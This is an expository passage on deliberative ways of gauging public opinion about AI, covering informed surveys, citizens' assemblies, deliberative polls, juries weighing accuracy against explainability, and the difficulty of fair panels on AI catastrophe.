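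Ordinary polls record the opinions people give without preparation. Some political scientists argue that governments should give more weight to what people would think after hearing the evidence and discussing it. The cheapest way to find out is to put the information into the survey. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, did this in a questionnaire on AI, telling respondents that early programs followed rigid instructions and that later ones gradually learned from examples and became somewhat autonomous. This moves respondents towards seeing AI as something that learns rather than something programmed before they answer. Surveys like this can reach thousands of people, but respondents read alone and can't question anyone, so the results depend heavily on who writes the text.

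In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose a few dozen people by lot, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members hear from and question experts and campaigners on different sides, talk in small groups with a facilitator, and write recommendations over several days or weekends. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, while it chaired the meetings of EU ministers. Sixty residents met over three weekends and wrote messages for European leaders.

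The deliberative poll, developed by the American political scientist James Fishkin, puts more weight on measurement. Organisers survey a random sample, bring some of its members together for a few days of briefings and discussion, and then ask them the same questions again. A control group answers both surveys without attending. The effect of deliberation is the change among participants minus the change in the control group, which removes the influence of the news at the time.

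Deliberation can change opinions a lot. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss policy. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying for legal status fell from 79% to 40%. Immigration was already a familiar and bitterly partisan subject, so opinions on AI, which are less settled, might move at least as much.

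The deliberations that organisers have held on AI have mostly concerned its everyday uses:

- Sabine van der Veer and colleagues ran two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 people who met for five days. The jurors had to choose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. For medical uses they preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much.
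- In October 2023 Stanford University and Meta brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for online discussions about chatbots. Most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a machine.

The jurors' answers are more useful to a regulator than a poll in which 86% want standards, because they show which standard people want in which setting and why. They also support Slovic's view of lay judgement. The jurors asked what was at stake for the patient or the defendant, and their answers changed accordingly, rather than simply objecting to machines that nobody can explain.

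But a deliberation on catastrophe would be harder to run fairly than one on hospital software, because experts agree roughly on what the software does, while a balanced panel on extinction would have to include people who put the chance near zero and people who put it above half. The choice of panel would then strongly influence the outcome. The Harvard audience whose estimates rose after a book talk heard mainly from one committed speaker, and an evening with the opposite effect would be easy to arrange. Organisers could let both camps approve the briefing materials and randomly choose which groups hear the alarmed case first. If the order changed the conclusions, they would know that the conclusions were fragile. They should also repeat the questions six months later.

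Even a well-run assembly is an imperfect measure of public opinion. A percentage based on 60 people has a margin of error of about 13 points, and most people who are invited decline, so those who attend may be unusually public-spirited. An assembly's recommendations also come from people who have learned things their neighbours haven't. A voter who dismisses the risk has no particular reason to change his mind because 60 strangers changed theirs, though he may accept their decision more readily than a minister's if he knows he could have been selected.

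Much then depends on what politicians do with the recommendations. Ireland put its assembly's proposal to legalise abortion to a referendum in 2018, and two-thirds of voters approved it. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 citizens "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. Members complained publicly that he had misled them.
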